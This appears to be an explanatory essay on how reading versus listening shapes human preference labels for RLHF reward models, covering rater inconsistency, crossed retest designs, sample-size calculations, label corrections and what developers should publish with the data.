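Removing a preference is straightforward when the developer knows which answer is right. Arena users strongly disliked refusals, including refusals of harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other scores did not clearly change.

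Length has no comparable standard. If a developer removes all of its effect, the reward model may undervalue thorough answers. Broukhim's listeners also favoured longer responses, so the preference does not come only from seeing the text. To estimate how much a medium adds to this preference, a developer needs judgments of the same responses in another medium. The method may also miss some effects, because the named features captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about raters' choices.

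### The missing comparison

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published reward models trained on the same response pairs judged through two media. Broukhim's 100 matched prompts are too few to train a useful reward model, and SpeechPref has no matching judgments from readers.

The van experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to testing how the medium affects a reward model. In the training and rewording experiments, the researchers trained separate reward functions on different groups' choices between the same pairs of paths. But those groups differed in their instructions, not in the medium.

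Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, trained reward models for speech on about 11,600 pairs of spoken dialogues. Some pairs set a human recording against a synthetic version of the same conversation, and others set a written style against a conversational one. On a test that paired human recordings with synthetic versions, their larger model preferred the human recording 97% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. This shows that a reward model can learn to tell human speech from synthetic speech. But the researchers decided in advance which side of each pair should win, so the study didn't test whether people who hear two responses would train a reward model differently from people who read them.

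The design that Kern and colleagues used for tweets could answer that question. One group of raters would read several thousand pairs of responses, another group would hear the same pairs, and researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's choices. Training a third model on the choices of a second group of readers would show how much two reward models differ when only the raters change.

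## Testing a dataset for effects of the medium and correcting them

A developer can test whether a medium affects preference data by asking raters to judge some pairs twice, with some repeats in the same medium and others in a different one. If raters change their choices more often when the medium changes than when it stays the same, the medium is affecting the data. This test is less expensive than training several reward models and provides much of the same information.

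The meaning of a disagreement between readers and listeners depends on whether raters have preferences before anyone asks. If they do, the medium affects how accurately the labels record those preferences, and a disagreement means that at least one group's labels contain errors. But if raters form their preferences while answering, reading and listening could produce different preferences without either being a mistake.

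### Settled, constructed and missing preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on two old ideas from research on human judgment. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. They may have answered only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

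A person with a constructed preference cares about what is at stake but forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out. Someone who compares two replies to a grieving user may value both warmth and practical advice, and the medium may affect which of these they notice. A list of support groups might look thorough on a page but sound cold when read by a synthetic voice.

Each possibility predicts a different result when raters judge the same pair twice.

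| What the rater has | Same choice in the same medium | Same choice in the other medium |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference that both media record well | Usually | Usually |
| A preference that depends on the medium | Usually | Less often |
| No preference | About half the time | About half the time |

The test can't settle the dispute by itself. A voice that always garbles the same name would also produce the second pattern, even though the rater's preference never changed. And raters who always pick the longer response would produce the first pattern without thinking about either response.

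### Conflicting ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had scored nearly the same text twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find.

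The figure of 136 overstates the inconsistency, because in about half of these cases the person was scoring different responses. Someone who gives 80 to a good answer and 50 to a worse answer to the same question is consistent. Only 65 cases involved identical responses, and in 44 of those the responses also came from the same model.

The researchers classified the 44 strictest cases as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 faults such as inattention, and 1 real but unsettled view. All 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk counted as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 over opinions, values or creative tasks did. This pattern partly reflects the method, since the researchers used the type of content as one factor in classifying each case. They also acknowledge that they examined only conflicting scores, so the 57% share of non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common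 non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

Their second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent in meaning. On those three, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

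The averages help explain these gaps. The first reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted people's scores in one direction. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, because the individual differences mostly cancelled out. However, nobody scored an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the wording rather than ordinary inconsistency. The 53% agreement between readers and listeners was hard to interpret for a similar reason.

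### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. This result uses all 150 prompts, not just the seven pairs. The researchers measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and compared this with the variation across a random selection of prompts. They then simulated panels of five raters drawn from the more consistent half, the less consistent half, or everyone.

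Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The total, 28 of 150 or 18.7%, is probably the source of the published figure. Removing the inconsistent half therefore changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Many of these verdicts were also easy to change, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases and aimed 64% of the prompts at the middle of the harm scale.

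The consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so dropping the other half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Another explanation is that careful distinctions count as inconsistency on their measure. Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a rater who scores them accordingly will look less consistent than one who gives everything about self-harm a score near 100.

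### Objections to the evidence

Inattention is a simpler explanation for conflicting scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that conflicts persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with content and wording. But these checks are easy to pass, and the evidence on wording comes from very few prompts, so inattention could still explain a good share of the conflicts.

Statisticians might object that a richer model, with separate terms for each rater and each item, could account for the inconsistency. The researchers respond that the remedy depends on the cause. A developer should discard an answer that reflects no opinion, but should fix the form if people misread it. This seems right, though neither approach can tell the causes apart without repeated judgments, which most preference datasets lack.

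They concede more to the objection that existing methods work well enough. No one yet knows how common these problems are, how much they harm trained models, or whether filtering raters improves a reward model. Their evidence is a good reason to test a dataset, but a much weaker reason to assume that most of its labels are empty.

### A crossed test

In a crossed test, every rater repeats some pairs in the same medium and some in a different one. The developer starts with several hundred pairs from the dataset and randomly assigns raters to read or hear them. A week or two later, each rater judges the same pairs again, with a randomly chosen half in the original medium and the rest in the other. The responses in each pair keep the same order both times, so that a change of order doesn't add to the disagreement.

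Some raters have to read first and others listen first, because if everyone read first, a change of mind over the intervening week could look like an effect of listening. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, also advise randomising the order of items across raters and recording how long each item takes and whether people revise their answers.

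Raters who remember their first choice may repeat it. If they recognise a response more easily in its original medium, memory will raise same-medium agreement more than cross-medium agreement, which will look like an effect of the medium. A longer gap between the two ratings reduces this risk. The developer can also avoid it by having two panels of readers and two panels of listeners, all different people, judge the same pairs. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) describes cross-replication reliability, a framework for assessing the quality of such ratings.

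For a cheaper check during ordinary work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents per judgment, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments costs $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is more useful for describing the whole group than for deciding whom to dismiss. That is too few repeats to grade individuals, because a rater who would make the same choice on 78% of repeats in the long run could easily score from 60% to 95% on 20.

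If the test shows a difference, the developer can vary one component at a time. Suppose one group read and clicked while the other listened and spoke. A third group could listen and click, which would separate the effect of hearing the responses from that of speaking the answer. A fourth could read text that appears word by word at the speed of the voice, which would separate the effect of hearing from that of the fixed pace. Broukhim and colleagues could not separate these last two effects in their experiment.

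### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose raters repeat their choice on 78% of pairs when the medium stays the same and on 70% when it changes. (The figures are invented.) The number of repeated pairs needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.78 − 0.70)²

or about 470. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle part is the random variation in the two rates. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 78% against 74%, would take about 1,780 pairs per condition.

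Each repeated pair requires two judgments, so the smaller test needs about 1,880 judgments, half by reading and half by listening. At the pay in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, this would cost about $670. The calculation treats every pair as independent, although one rater's answers tend to resemble each other. If each rater worked in only one condition and contributed 20 pairs, a correlation of 0.05 between a rater's answers would nearly double the number needed. Giving every rater both kinds of repeat avoids most of that increase, because each rater's answers in one condition are compared with their own answers in the other.

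The developer can also use the two rates to estimate how closely preferences in the two media correspond. Random clicking would produce 50% agreement, so the developer can double each rate and subtract one, which gives 0.56 for the same medium and 0.40 across media. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.71. If memory has no effect and readers and listeners are about equally consistent, this is roughly the correlation between raters' leanings in the two media. A value of 1 would mean the medium makes no difference beyond the usual noise.

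Agreement rates don't show the direction of a change. In the example, raters switched on 30% of the 470 cross-medium pairs, or 141. If 95 of those switches were from the longer response when reading to the shorter one when listening, and 46 went the other way, listening moved choices towards shorter responses by about 10 percentage points. If the switches split 71 to 70, the medium changed individual choices without favouring either length. A reward model can learn a shift in one direction and apply it to new prompts, so the developer should count the switches in each direction for length, formatting and any other feature the medium might affect.

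### Corrections and their assumptions

The mildest correction is the one described earlier, a separate cut-off for ties in each medium. It assumes that the medium stretches or compresses the scale but doesn't change the order of the responses, so it can't correct a pair where the medium changed which response won.

A developer can also add a term for the medium to the reward model. Simply adding a fixed amount to the score of every spoken response does nothing, because the amount cancels out. The term must involve something that differs between the responses, such as length:

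p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ + b × s × (w₁ − w₂))))

Here s is 1 if the rater heard the responses and 0 if the rater read them, w₁ and w₂ are the responses' lengths in hundreds of words, and b is the effect of listening on the preference for length. Suppose one response is 100 words longer than the other, and readers choose it 60% of the time while listeners choose it 50% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 for readers and 0 for listeners, so b is −0.41. Setting s to 0 then predicts readers' choices and setting it to 1 predicts listeners' choices, but the formula gives no basis for deciding which group is right.

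This correction assumes that the medium affects preferences only through length. Broukhim and colleagues found effects that varied from prompt to prompt, and a single length term would miss any effects with other causes. A more flexible reward model could take the medium as an input and learn separate scores for a response depending on whether people read it or hear it, but it would need many judgments in both media.

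Balancing the order of responses assumes that coming second gives about the same advantage in every pair. If it does, balancing leaves the winner unchanged but slightly shrinks the measured gap. For example, if the true gap is 1 in log-odds and coming second adds 0.5, the better response wins 72% of the balanced choices instead of 73%. Including a term for order in the preference model removes this error.

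Survey researchers have longer experience of combining media that attract different people. Roberts (2007), in *Mixing modes of data collection in surveys*, reports that telephone samples tended to include fewer older people and fewer people with little education than face-to-face samples. Weighting can correct for such differences. If older people make up 40% of readers but only 20% of listeners, the developer can give each older listener a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.75. This assumes that older people who agreed to listen have the same preferences as those who refused, and it doesn't correct for any effect that listening itself had on the answers.

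Eckman and colleagues point out that large datasets often have only about three raters per item, too few to represent a population. They describe a simulation that copies labels to correct the proportions of different types of rater. If an item has six labels from one type of rater but only three from another, the method uses each of the three twice. The copies add no new information.

Removing inconsistent raters to clean the data can change whose views count. In the harm data, it would remove people who tended to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so checking raters' ages or politics would probably not reveal the change. A developer who filters raters should compare the average judgments before and after.

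Collecting the affected judgments again requires the fewest assumptions. The developer should choose pairs by a rule set in advance, such as all pairs whose responses differ in length by more than 100 words. Collecting new judgments only for pairs whose winners look wrong would bias the data towards the developer's own taste.

### When the medium and the raters differ together

Suppose every reader in a dataset is a programmer in their thirties and every listener is a retired volunteer. Readers choose the longer response 60% of the time, and listeners choose it 50% of the time. The difference might come entirely from the medium or entirely from the raters. Or listening might raise the preference for longer responses by 5 points while retired people's tastes lower it by 15. The data fit all of these explanations equally well.

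More data of the same kind would not help. Weighting would not help either, because the dataset contains no retired readers whose answers could count for more. Statistical software may still produce an estimate if the developer assumes both groups have the same tastes, but the estimate depends entirely on that assumption.

The problem is less obvious when raters choose their own medium, because the two groups may match in age and education but differ in how much they like to talk, which hardly anyone measures. Random assignment does not fully prevent this, because so many people drop out when asked to speak.

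The developer can fix this by having some programmers listen and some retired volunteers read, then comparing the two media within each group to measure the medium's effect on that group. If the original raters are no longer available, the developer can recruit similar people, but has to assume that they would have answered as the original raters did.

### Deciding which medium to trust

A well-run test may show that readers and listeners prefer different condolence messages. The developer then has to choose which preferences to follow, and the obvious default is to match the medium users will encounter. But users may not notice what matters in that medium. For example, the listeners who liked an incomplete six-month wrestling story would presumably have liked it less by the fourth month.

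The developer could instead trust the medium that allows the most checking, usually text with plenty of time and access to sources. That works for a medication dose but is less convincing for a condolence message, where there is little to look up and a reader may notice layout details that a listener would never encounter.

A third option is to ask raters which of their two choices they stand by. Ghafouri and colleagues worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Asking raters to reflect might reduce that risk. But people also reflect in some medium, and they may endorse whatever is in front of them. Most of Wu's participants did not notice when the page showed them a response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Raters should at least see both responses again, without being told which one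 they chose in which medium.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters can have three different roles. The choice of medium depends on which role the developer has in mind. Under extension, raters try to judge as the developer would. Under evidence, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, a representative group decides how the model should behave, and its verdict counts because of whom it represents. The roles and examples in the table are Coyne's, and the last column applies them to the choice of medium.

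| Question | Role of raters | Suitable medium |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension | The one in which raters best match the developer's own judgments of the finished product |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Text, with time and sources |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Evidence about a community's views | The one users will meet, with answers kept private |
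| Should the model take a position on a disputed election? | Authority | One that everybody selected can use, with time to reflect |

The roles also call for different checks. Comparing raters with the developer's own labels makes sense under extension. The InstructGPT researchers, who said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, chose raters partly by this comparison. Coyne argues that it is inappropriate under authority, where raters are supposed to be independent of the developer. Agreement between raters is also a poor test of quality when they are meant to represent people who disagree. Having raters judge the same item again is useful in every role, because it compares each rater only with their own earlier judgment.

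Authority is the most demanding role for raters to fill. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority. A group has it only if it is random or representative and the developer agrees to give its decisions real weight. A medium that drives away people who dislike speaking or have trouble reading makes the group less representative. Few paid rating projects seem to meet these conditions.

One response can raise several of these questions at once. A spoken answer about a medicine should state the right dose and also sound kind. Coyne recommends collecting judgments of such qualities separately. A developer could have some raters check the dose in text and others judge the tone by ear. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how much each quality should count. In this example, the developer might reasonably reject any answer with the wrong dose before considering tone.

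Raters also need to know whose standard to apply. The InstructGPT instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". According to Coyne, this leaves it unclear whether they should follow company policy, their own views or those of the community. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) identify differing interpretations as one source of systematic variation in labels. If readers take "helpful" to mean informative and listeners take it to mean supportive, a crossed test will find an effect of the medium even though nobody's preferences have changed. Repeated judgments can't reveal this, because each group applies its own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria.

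### What to publish with the data

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a combination of survey research and content moderation, since it gathers people's judgments and uses them to determine what a model may say. They examined OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They find that current practice falls below the standards of survey research in defining the population that raters represent, establishing what the questions measure, and combining and interpreting the answers. They conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess deployed models from the standpoint of people with different values.

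Eckman and colleagues ask machine learning researchers to release their instructions, screenshots of the interface and an account of how they selected raters. To let others test for effects of the medium, a dataset should also include some details for each judgment:

- the presentation and response media, including the voice and its speed
- the order of the responses, any time limit, and the response time
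- whether the rater could call a tie
- a code that links judgments by the same rater without identifying the person

The dataset's documentation should explain how raters came to use each medium, how many dropped out of each, and who could see their answers. If the developer ran a crossed test, the documentation should report both the same-medium and cross-medium agreement rates, since the second is hard to interpret without the first. Developers who correct the labels should also publish the originals, so that others can make corrections based on different assumptions.

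A developer should also say which role the raters had. Coyne warns about companies that present raters as independent judges or representatives of the public while keeping control over the results. Such a company might appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had little power over it. Publishing the rules for removing raters would help outsiders notice this control, particularly if raters could be removed for disagreeing with the company's staff.

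To protect raters' privacy, the developer can withhold voice recordings and release checked transcripts with personal details removed, along with each rater's choice.
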